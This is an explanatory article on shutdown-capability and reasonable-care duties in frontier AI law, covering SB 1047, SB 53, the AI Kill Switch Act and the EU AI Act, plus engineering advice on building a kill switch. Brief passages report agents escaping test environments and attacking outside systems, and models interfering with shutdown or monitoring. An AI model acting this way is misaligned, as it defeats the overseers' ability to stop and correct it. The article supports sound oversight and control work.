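# Shutdown capability and reasonable care in frontier AI safety law: what the duties demand and how compliance can be judged

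## The two duties and where the law stands

Frontier AI safety law consists of the statutes, bills and court-made liability rules that deal with disasters the most capable AI models might cause. Nearly all the legislation dates from 2024 or later, and the most important so far comes from California, New York, the European Union and the United States Congress. Two duties for AI companies recur in this body of law: to be able to shut their AI systems down, and to take reasonable care that those systems do not cause catastrophic harm. American legislators have proposed the shutdown duty repeatedly since 2024, but none of the proposals described below had become law by the start of December 2026. The care duty has a firmer legal basis because ordinary negligence law already imposes a version of it.

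### Being able to stop, and taking care

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and its developer is the company that trains it. Legislators need a measurable threshold and usually base it on the cost of training or the amount of computation used. California's current statute sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, would set it at $100 million of computing at American cloud prices and add a revenue test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

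Training produces a set of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model to produce outputs or actions, which is called inference. A customer who trains the weights further makes a derivative, a term that also covers unmodified copies. An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks by itself, with software tools and access rights that let it run code or move money without a person approving each step. Critical harm is harm above a threshold in a statute. In California's 2024 bill, this meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, while some later laws use the term "catastrophic risk".

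A duty to have a capability concerns equipment, staff and procedures. An inspector can check compliance at any time by asking the company to stop a system and timing how long it takes. A duty of conduct concerns the developer's decisions about what to test, what to release and to whom, and how to respond to warnings. Compliance with that duty can't be established by a timed test and is usually judged after something has gone wrong.

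A developer can have the capability to shut down its model and still fail to take reasonable care. Suppose it can cut off every running copy in four minutes and rehearses this every month. It would still fail to take reasonable care if it released the model even though its own tests indicated that a novice could use it to make a dangerous pathogen. It would also fail if one of its agents began breaking into outside networks and the managers on duty left the agent running because they were worried about lost revenue. Neither failure would breach the shutdown duty, which requires only that the developer be able to stop the model.

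A developer may also take reasonable care and still be unable to shut its model down. For example, it might test the model for months, restrict its customers, and license the weights to a hospital group that runs them in its own data centre, where the developer cannot switch them off. Whether it has breached a shutdown duty depends on how far the clause applies beyond the developer's own machines. The two duties can overlap, because a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may well consider whether it could have stopped the model. Even a company with no statutory shutdown duty therefore has a reason to build the capability.

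Lawyers also distinguish rules, which specify in advance exactly what to do, such as stopping at a red light, from standards, which describe a quality of conduct, such as driving safely, and leave a judge to apply it later. Reasonable care is a standard. A shutdown duty looks more like a rule, but it often requires judgment too. The official digest of California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, describes a capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", so someone has to decide how quickly a developer must act to meet that requirement.

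### The instruments and their status

| Date | Instrument | On shutdown | On care | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | California SB 1047 | Capability for a prompt full shutdown | Reasonable care against critical harm | Never law: Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | No general duty on frontier developers; regulators can have a model withdrawn from the market | Assess and reduce systemic risks | In force; duties on model providers since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
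| 2025 | California SB 53 | None | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| 2025 | New York RAISE Act | None | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Capability to throttle, suspend or shut down; federal power to order it | No general duty | Bill in a House committee |
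| 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | None reported | Public frameworks covering catastrophic risk | Bill; a sponsor outlined changes in November |
| September 2026 | AI Emergency Button Act (Senator Kennedy) | Capability for humans to shut a system down | No general duty | Blocked in the Senate |
| September 2026 | Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft | None reported; federal power to block unsafe models | Prove reasonable steps on request | Draft; talks at a standstill in late September |
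| November 2026 | California agency recommendations | Shutdown protocols; state power to order a shutdown | State-set baseline standards | Recommendations only |

None of these laws currently requires a frontier developer to have a shutdown capability. SB 53 comes closest, though indirectly. It requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so if the framework promises a shutdown capability, that promise becomes an enforceable duty. The EU Act mentions a stop button, but only for systems in listed high-risk uses such as hiring.

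Duties that bear on care are legally binding. In California, SB 53 requires safety frameworks, transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). California's Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO) fairly describes these requirements as largely a matter of public reporting. A developer can breach SB 53 by staying silent about a risk or departing from its own framework, but the statute, unlike SB 1047, contains no general duty to be careful. The EU Act comes closer to imposing one, since providers of the most powerful models must reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. AI companies are also subject to negligence law, like anyone else, and can be held liable in civil court for harm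 caused by failing to take reasonable care where they had a duty to do so. Courts have yet to settle much about how negligence law applies to them.

### Congress in the last months of 2026

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill's stated purpose, in the official U.S. Congress record *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is to require certain entities to maintain a technical capability to shut down certain technology. The sponsors' summary in Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) also includes throttling and suspension in that capability.

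The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, a power separate from the capability and care duties, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department would have 90 days after enactment to write its rules, and companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast reports daily fines of up to $2 million, rising to $20 million for a company that defies an emergency order. The maximum daily penalty for lacking a shutdown capability would therefore be a tenth of the maximum for refusing an order to use it.

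On 30 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors must start again.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried a faster route with the AI Emergency Button Act. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that the Senate blocked it in September. Mark (2026), in the blog post *AI kill switch bill is dead*, names Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, as the senator who stopped the attempt at quick passage. The Senate can pass a bill without debate only if nobody objects, so one objection was enough, and the outcome is weak evidence of how a majority would have voted.

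The federal text that addresses care in most detail is an unpublished draft that Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, spent the autumn working on. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described it on 10 September as the only viable option before 2027, citing people who had spoken to the news outlet Semafor. Negotiators were debating a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Courts generally assess negligence only after an injury, but under this duty a company would have to show its care on demand, before any harm had occurred. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would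 also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any markup, the committee session where members amend a bill and vote on it, would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election. On 19 November, Giella still found little progress towards writing new federal standards into law.

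Part of the reason is the White House. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that President Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and written that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry could regulate itself and that a moratorium would cost America its lead over China. Some Democrats, including Maria Cantwell, their senior member on the Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch federal law that would displace stronger state laws.

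Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also raises a technical objection. He prefers mandatory monitoring and told NBC that models do not yet seize computers by themselves and resist being shut down. This weakens the case for a kill switch as protection against a model that resists. It is less relevant to a more ordinary failure that a shutdown duty would also cover, in which a company discovers in an emergency that nobody on duty has the authority or the access to stop a system.

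Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are debating how to set guardrails quickly and that one senator has proposed a select committee. Before the vote, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a federal shutdown or reasonable-care duty would need either his signature or many Republican votes.

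### California's second attempt

California's SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He then appointed a working group whose report became the basis of SB 53, which left the shutdown duty out. On 18 September 2026, after several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and attacked outside systems, Newsom signed an executive order that revived the idea. The order told two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how the law might require a kill switch, independent checks on safety frameworks, and wider incident reporting, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. It did not itself require a shutoff, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Five days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces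 world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) still listed the switch among proposals "under consideration".

The recommendations, published on 18 November, would have companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and replace company-written safety standards with a baseline set by the state. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents them as action, but each one needs legislation. Newsom has suggested a special session. His term ends in January 2027, so the proposals will pass to his successor unless legislators act within weeks. Earlier in the autumn, Newsom signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. Both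 concern who may check a developer's work, and neither requires a shutdown capability, as the governor's office describes them.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Congress has passed no such statute for frontier AI safety, so the duties in SB 53 stand.

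The White House has tried other means of displacing state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order, covered in The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), told the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and used federal funding as leverage. A policy framework in March 2026 repeated the call for a single national standard, as Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* notes. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these moves and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The claim is well founded for presidents, since an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. But a federal regulation can pre-empt state law where Congress has given the agency that power, so the claim about agencies is too broad.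 The dispute is over whether any existing statute gives an agency that power for AI models.

Congress may yet supply one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have overridden state rules for three years. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Accounts differ on whether the bill kept the three-year limit. Roll Call attached the limit to the bill in September, while Broadband Breakfast attributes it to the June draft. A state shutdown law might survive because shutdown is not among the bill's three subjects, though developers would surely dispute this.

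On 19 November Trahan published an outline that takes the opposite approach. It would make the federal law a floor, displacing weaker state laws but keeping those that protect more. A ceiling, which Lieu has said he would reject, would forbid states to go further than the federal law. The choice determines whether developers face one set of duties or several. It may also affect negligence claims, which arise mostly under state law and which a broadly worded ceiling could limit unless Congress preserved them. No bill text had followed the outline by the end of November. Until Congress enacts something, a developer that delays complying with SB 53 in the hope of federal relief risks penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

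## What a shutdown clause requires to be stopped

A shutdown clause is the part of a bill or statute that sets out what a company must be able to stop. The proposals differ more than their shared nickname, "kill switch", suggests. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear what such a switch would shut off. For any particular clause, five questions bring out most of the answer:

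1. What must stop? Training, inference, customers' access and the software through which an agent acts are separate things, and a company can stop one while the others carry on.
2. Whose copies count? A model may be running on its developer's machines, on a cloud company's, on a customer's, or on the laptop of someone who downloaded it.
3. How fast must it happen?
4. What state must the stop leave behind? A hospital or power grid may depend on the model.
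5. Who has to comply? Thresholds of computing power, money and type of use usually decide this.

### SB 1047's "full shutdown"

SB 1047 never became law, but its definition of a shutdown is the most detailed of the American ones, and California's legislators would probably start from it if they took up the state agencies' November recommendations. The final text, in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), defines a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model (the bill's term for a frontier model), any covered model that a developer controls, and all derivatives that a developer controls. The control condition applies to the model and its derivatives but not to the training, presumably because the drafters assumed that developers control their own training runs.

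A copy combined with other software also counts as a derivative, so an agent built on the model would have to stop along with the model itself. The definition wouldn't cover a program that the agent had written and left running on someone else's server, because no model runs inside it.

Fine-tuned copies, which someone has trained further, are harder to classify. SB 1047 sorts them by the computing power used in the extra training. If that training uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million, the result is a new covered model, and whoever made it becomes a developer who must build a shutdown capability for it. Copies fine-tuned with less computing power were evidently meant to be derivatives. But the definition covers fine-tuning with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. If that cost is the cost of the fine-tuning,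 a copy that a customer fine-tuned for $200,000 is neither a covered model nor a derivative, and the original developer need not be able to stop it, even on the developer's own servers. If it is the cost of the full 3 × 10^25 operations, the copy is a derivative. A court would probably have treated it as a derivative, because the bill required courts to construe it liberally and the narrow reading would have exempted most customers' copies. Anyone reusing the definition should remove this ambiguity.

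The bill doesn't set a time limit for "promptly", but it would have indirectly required developers to set one. Each developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, explaining in detail how it would meet its obligations, with requirements objective enough for a third party to check. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Repeating the word "promptly" would hardly have satisfied an auditor, so the developer would have had to commit to specific limits, perhaps ten minutes for inference and an hour for a training run. The weakness is that developers would have chosen these limits themselves.

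SB 1047 set few requirements for what happens after a shutdown. A developer carrying out a full shutdown would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but would not have had to provide a backup or bring anything to a safe state. The clause covers the shutdown of "particular" derivatives as well as the whole model, so a developer taking it seriously would have needed to know which copies served critical infrastructure, such as a water utility. A developer could also have used the clause as an excuse for delay, but not for lacking the capability to shut down, because the clause governs how a shutdown is carried out.

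The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices on the day training began. Coverage did not depend on the developer's revenue or on whether the model was on sale. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar figure, which would have risen only with inflation. Developers would have needed a shutdown capability before training started, and a developer without one would have faced a court order to build it. Civil penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

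A separate section applied to companies that rent out computing clusters, defined as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that minimum, running at full speed, would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to identify the customer, ask about its purpose, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. The shutdown duty was wider than the developer's in that it covered all of the customer's models on those machines, including small ones. Unlike developers, operators were not instructed to consider critical infrastructure. The fines were small for a cloud company, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

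### Why open-weight developers objected

The draft of February 2024 went further than the final bill. It defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, and all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", including rented machines. Because the draft did not specify which person, it would, read literally, have required a developer to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's computer.

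Developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights for anyone to download, could not meet this requirement because they have no connection to the machines that run downloaded copies. The capability also had to exist before training began, so a developer who intended to publish the weights could not lawfully have started training. Open-weight developers therefore regarded the clause as a ban on publishing the largest models, although the bill did not mention one.

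Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August 2024, according to the version history of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and narrowed the definition to what a developer controls. Both houses passed the 22 August wording a week later. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that August that programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded models if they feared someone might delete them. The February wording gave that fear a basis, but the final wording gave it very little, because developers had no duty over downloaded copies. The closest remaining power was the cluster operator's ability to stop rented machines.

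The amendment's drawback is that a developer that publishes its weights has no shutdown duty for the copies it has given away, including those from which users have stripped the safeguards. The final bill covered those copies only through its reasonable-care clause. That is defensible, since a law can't usefully require the impossible, but it means the most important decision about an open-weight model is whether to publish it.

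The bill also does not define "control". Suppose a developer licenses its model to a cloud company, which runs it for customers, and the contract lets the developer withdraw the model at a day's notice. The developer has legal but not physical control. The February draft would have covered this case because it expressly included machines that someone else provided by agreement. Under the final text, a careful developer would have assumed that contractual control counts and negotiated for faster withdrawal.

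### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would instead impose the duty through a rule, so an engineer would need to read the rule as well as the statute. The bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, to write the rule within 90 days of enactment and renew it every year.

The rule must require a company to be able to stop inference, end access for users, suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and "shut down such technology". Suspension is the most precise of these four capabilities, and SB 1047 did not require anything as selective. Suspension applies where the company or the Secretary identifies a risk of a serious incident, or of a breach of the law or the company's terms of service. A company could therefore cut off one customer whose agents were attacking a bank, or every customer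 using the model in a certain way, without interrupting anyone else.

The bill does not define "shut down". Lawyers presume that every item on a statutory list adds something, so the phrase ought to mean more than stopping inference and ending access. It might mean halting further training or closing down the software around the model. It almost certainly doesn't mean deleting the weights, because a company that receives an emergency order must preserve them. The list leaves a gap by not mentioning training, because a company could comply with the three specific items while a training run continued. The bill covers agents better than SB 1047, because its definition of an AI system expressly includes software and tools that operate autonomously by using AI.

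A second list contains measures the Secretary must consider requiring but need not adopt:

- throttling, which means slowing the model's output or reducing users' access or the computing power available to it;
- disabling or restricting one of the model's capabilities;
- suspending the model, or shutting it down;
- moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

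The bill lists throttling only among the measures the Secretary must consider, so a company would have to provide it only if the Secretary chose to include it. Congressman Ted Lieu's summary, however, includes throttling in the required capability. The backup provision, the closest the bill comes to a safe state, is also only a measure to consider. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

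The bill sets no time limit for a stop. A company under an emergency order must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has carried out the order, but that phrase is no more exact than "promptly". The Secretary could set a specific time limit in the rule. Voluntary standards for shutting down a model are due within 180 days of enactment, so companies might have to comply with the binding rule for three months before the standards appeared.

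The bill applies only to companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate a covered technology or a system that incorporates one. It must make that technology available to third parties through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. It must also have earned, with its affiliates, at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A technology is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. The bill exempts companies that provide the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

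None of these conditions requires the company to have trained the model. A cloud company that hosts someone else's frontier model and earns enough from it would have to comply, while a developer funded by investors instead of revenue would not. The cost test is also less precise than SB 1047's. "Developed" may include failed experiments as well as the final training run, and the test doesn't specify a date for "prevailing" prices, so a model that cost $120 million to train might fall below the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

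If the revenue must come from the particular model, a model released in January 2027 would be exempt for its first year because it had no revenue in 2026, even if it were the newest and most capable on the market. On the better reading, once an older product has brought the company within the definition, the company must be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", and those words can include its new models. The Secretary must update both definitions within the first 90 days and annually afterwards, and could use the rule to remove the doubt.

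The bill also excuses a trivial (*de minimis*) violation, or a "technical defect" that causes a violation, if the company corrects it within 30 days of its discovery. The defect need not be trivial. On its face, a kill switch that doesn't work at all is a technical defect, so a company that found the fault in a drill and repaired it in four weeks would owe nothing. That is a sensible reward for testing. But the 30 days run from discovery, however long the fault has existed, and the bill does not specify whose discovery counts. A company that never tests its switch might therefore claim the full 30 days when an inspector finds the fault. Requiring regular tests would close this loophole, but the bill does not require them.

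### Kennedy's emergency button and the EU's stop button

Less public information is available about Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, describes a requirement that developers build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) describes a kill switch for rogue AI. *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says the bill applies to companies' "superintelligent" models.

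A duty over AI systems in general would cover a great many companies, while a duty over superintelligent models might cover none, since a developer could argue that its model had not reached that level. A threshold of computing power or cost avoids this argument, because a company can calculate it before training. The press accounts also give no deadline for stopping a system, no required state for the system after the stop, and no rule about copies outside the company. Legislators normally work out such details in committee hearings, but Kennedy was trying to pass the bill without hearings. Paul told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor, which has some force as an objection to passing a shutdown clause this way.

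Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act's listed high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the management of critical infrastructure, and safety components of certain products also count as high-risk.

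Article 14 covers the fourth question better than any of the American texts because it requires the system to stop in a safe state. Its provisions on the other four questions have little relevance to frontier models. The stop button halts one system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, while the underlying model keeps running for everyone else. The person who presses it works for the organisation using the system. The article sets no time limit for stopping, and whether it applies does not depend on a model's size or training cost.

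### Three test cases

The clauses differ in how they apply to an unreleased model used only inside the company that trained it, a model whose weights are public, and a customer's fine-tuned copy on another firm's servers.

Suppose a developer has trained a model for $300 million and uses it to write code and run experiments, but has not released it. SB 1047 would have covered the model from before training began. Whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers it depends on what else the company sells. If the company sells nothing, the bill does not apply, however capable the model is, because the company has no third-party users or revenue. If the company earns billions from an older model, it is a covered entity, and on a literal reading it must be able to stop the unreleased model too. Its lawyers would argue that Congress wrote the definition around technology offered to third parties. The literal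 reading is stronger, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on it. Several of the 2026 incidents began with agents in test environments, so the law should clearly cover models that customers never see. Article 14 would apply only if the company itself used the model for a high-risk purpose in the EU, such as screening job applicants.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot shut down the copies other people download, whatever the law requires. SB 1047's final text would have required it to be able to shut down only the copies it still controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act appears to reach a similar result. It refers to an interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", and a court would probably not count a download as similar, because the first two keep the model on the provider's machines. A developer that only published weights would then fall outside the bill, while a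 large company hosting the same model for paying customers could fall inside it and have to be able to shut down its own hosted copies. When the Secretary revises the definitions, one factor to consider is how companies make weights available, so the revised rule might cover open-weight developers, though they still could not shut down downloaded copies.

The widest gap concerns the customer's copy. Suppose a bank licenses a model's weights, spends $200,000 fine-tuning them to assess loan applications, and runs the result on servers it rents from a cloud company. Under SB 1047, none of the three companies that share responsibility for this copy would have had to be able to stop it. The developer doesn't control the copy, so it would have had no duty unless its licence gave it enough control to count. The bank spent far too little to become a developer itself. The cloud company would have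 had a duty only if the bank rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, and running a loan assessor takes far less.

The answer could be different if the bank had fine-tuned the model through the developer's online service, because the copy would then run on servers the developer controls. SB 1047 would have required the developer to be able to stop that copy, provided a court read the fine-tuning definition sensibly. An auditor should therefore ask where each fine-tuned copy runs and who can cut off access to it.

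Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the bank is not covered either, since it offers the model to no one and earns far less than $500 million from it. The copy would then be covered only if it is still a technology "of" the developer. If the Secretary took that view, developers would have to build a remote cut-off into every licensed copy, and customers would have to accept that another company could halt their loan department. A change that large needs a definition of derivatives, which the bill lacks.

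The EU's stop-button requirement applies here because assessing individuals' creditworthiness is a listed high-risk use. A company that adapts a general-purpose model to such a use becomes the provider of the resulting system and takes on a provider's duties. If the bank operates in the EU, it must therefore build the stop button itself.

| Text | What must stop, and how fast | Model used only in-house | Public weights | Customer's copy on another firm's servers |
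|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, developers (vetoed) | Training, the model and its derivatives; "promptly" | Covers it from before training | Covers copies the developer controls; misses downloads | Misses it unless the developer keeps control |
| SB 1047, cluster operators (vetoed) | Rented machines that train or run the customer's models; "promptly" | Covers it only on a large rented cluster | Covers copies only on a large rented cluster | Misses most, because customers rent too little |
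| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Inference, user access, chosen accounts or uses, and the "technology"; no time limit | Probably covers it if the company already earns $500 million from another covered model; otherwise misses it | Covers large hosts' own copies; probably misses downloads | Misses it unless the copy counts as the developer's technology |
| AI Emergency Button Act (blocked) | AI systems, or only "superintelligent" ones, depending on the account; no time reported | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
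| EU AI Act, Article 14 | One high-risk system, brought to a safe state; no time limit | Misses it outside high-risk uses | Covers high-risk systems built on the model; misses other uses | Covers high-risk uses such as credit scoring |

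## Building a shutdown capability

Shutdown clauses leave the engineering to companies, which have few public designs to copy. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, found that no frontier developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. Two language models also sorted some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm for the article, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that Perez kept. Where someone might have stopped an agent but nobody did, the usual reason was a lack of technical capacity, whereas for fraud and deepfakes it was a lack of legal authority. The 80% figure is rough because reported incidents are a skewed sample, but the result for agents suggests that legal powers to stop them will achieve little until someone builds the technical means.

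### Listing every copy and cutting off users

The work starts with an inventory of every running copy of the model, because nobody can stop a copy they have forgotten. Each entry needs the version, the machines it runs on, the people using it, the accounts and tools it can reach, the services that depend on it, and the name of someone who can stop it at any hour. The easiest copies to miss are minor ones, such as a half-trained version that a researcher loaded for a short experiment or a copy lent to an outside tester.

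An inventory that staff update by hand will soon be wrong. A more reliable design encrypts the weights and releases the decryption key only to machines listed in the inventory, so an unlisted copy can't start. An auditor can check the inventory against the cloud bills, and someone should explain any cluster the company is paying for that isn't listed.

Most customers reach a model through a gateway, a set of servers that checks each account before passing a request on. Closing the gateway cuts off everyone who uses it within minutes, and engineers can also use it to suspend or slow a single account. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, describes an off-switch with four settings: limit the rate of requests, suspend a customer, retire a version of the model, or close the whole platform. Four vendors offered partial versions of this switch.

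Throttling is appropriate when the evidence of misuse is weak. If a customer's agents may be probing a bank's network, cutting that customer from 1,000 requests a minute to 10 slows any attack while an analyst investigates, and an innocent customer gets only an hour of poor service. But if a single answer could do the damage, such as by supplying a missing step in making a pathogen, the developer has to block the subject or the account.

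Selective cut-offs also depend on what the company knows about its users. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites a news report that it had 90 minutes to do so. A developer that expects such orders should record in advance the user details it might have to sort by. Nationality is sensitive information to collect from millions of people, but a company can easily ask its business customers whether they run critical infrastructure.

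### Stopping inference and training

After the gateway closes, the model may still be processing overnight jobs or running agents. To stop inference, engineers have to end the program that holds the weights on every server, at every cloud company. Large services also run software that automatically replaces failed servers, and it will restart the model unless engineers disable it first.

A developer can shut down a model from one central console or from separate switches at each site. A console reaches every site at once and lets staff confirm in one place that all copies have stopped, but an outage or an intruder there could block the shutdown. Separate switches don't depend on a single console, but someone has to reach every site and may miss one. A developer can combine the two by giving each server a permit that expires after, say, ten minutes unless the console renews it, so that a server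 that loses contact with the console stops by itself.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends the same default for automatic circuit breakers, that the system should disconnect if the breaker itself is compromised. But with this default, a fault in the permit service also stops healthy copies. A copy that a hospital relies on might therefore carry a permit lasting several hours, with someone on site who can end the permit sooner.

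Rolling back to an earlier version keeps the service running and works if the latest version introduced the problem, but not if the older version has the same weakness or an attacker has valid passwords. The older version also has to be ready, because loading archived weights onto thousands of servers may take longer than customers can wait. Perez notes that Microsoft's internal standard calls for a rollback plan that covers the time needed to reach all endpoints.

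Halting a training run causes comparatively little disruption. Engineers save a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the weights, then stop the software that assigns work to the chips and disable its automatic restart. If they have no time to save, they lose only the work since the last checkpoint. Models may use tools during training, for instance to practise running code, so engineers must stop those practice environments as well. Each checkpoint is a copy of the model that someone could run, so it belongs in the inventory.

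The developer must also decide who can shut a model down and whether one person can do it alone. If only one executive can, no one can stop the model when she is unreachable. Letting any of two hundred engineers do it alone means that one angry or deceived employee can take down services that other people need. A reasonable compromise is to let any member of a small on-duty team stop a model but require two people to restart it. If a shutdown would affect hospitals or power companies, requiring two people to stop the model may also be justified, provided two are always on duty.

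The system must also verify who is giving the command. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Cutting off agents and internal copies

When a model is asked to send an email, it produces only a request, which a separate program holding the email account's password carries out. Perez concludes that engineers can stop an agent through that program, by revoking a password or closing an account, whatever the model produces. In an emergency, this step should come first because it stops the agent from acting while slower work on the servers continues.

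Agents can start other agents and pass access on to them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for agents, describes a design in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Its example is OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in isolation, which issues new credentials after a restart and invalidates the old ones. Without such a design, staff have to find each credential separately. They must also look for tasks that the agent scheduled before it was stopped, because another program will still run them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, which leaves fewer to revoke.

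Researchers have found that some models interfere with shutdown or monitoring, so the switch must run on machines and accounts that the model cannot reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, likewise places the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning. Engineers also need separate systems for themselves, because they may lock themselves out halfway through a shutdown if their login page, alarms and chat software all run on the cloud service they are shutting down.

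The developer's own staff also use the model to write code and run experiments, and these internal copies may have access to the systems that store the weights. They need the same permits and revocable credentials as customers' copies. The Singapore report notes that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI. Stopping a model might therefore switch off the monitor that watches another one. The inventory should record any safety work that each copy does and name the person or the different model that takes over.

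### Binding partners and preserving evidence

Perez points out that the developer, the company deploying an agent and the operator of the servers can each stop only part of the system. Contracts have to coordinate their actions. A useful contract with a cloud company or licensee sets a maximum time for stopping, names a contact available at any hour, and requires the partner to keep its own inventory and impose the same terms on anyone it supplies. It should also protect a partner that stops a model in good faith on a false alarm, because otherwise the partner will want legal advice before acting.

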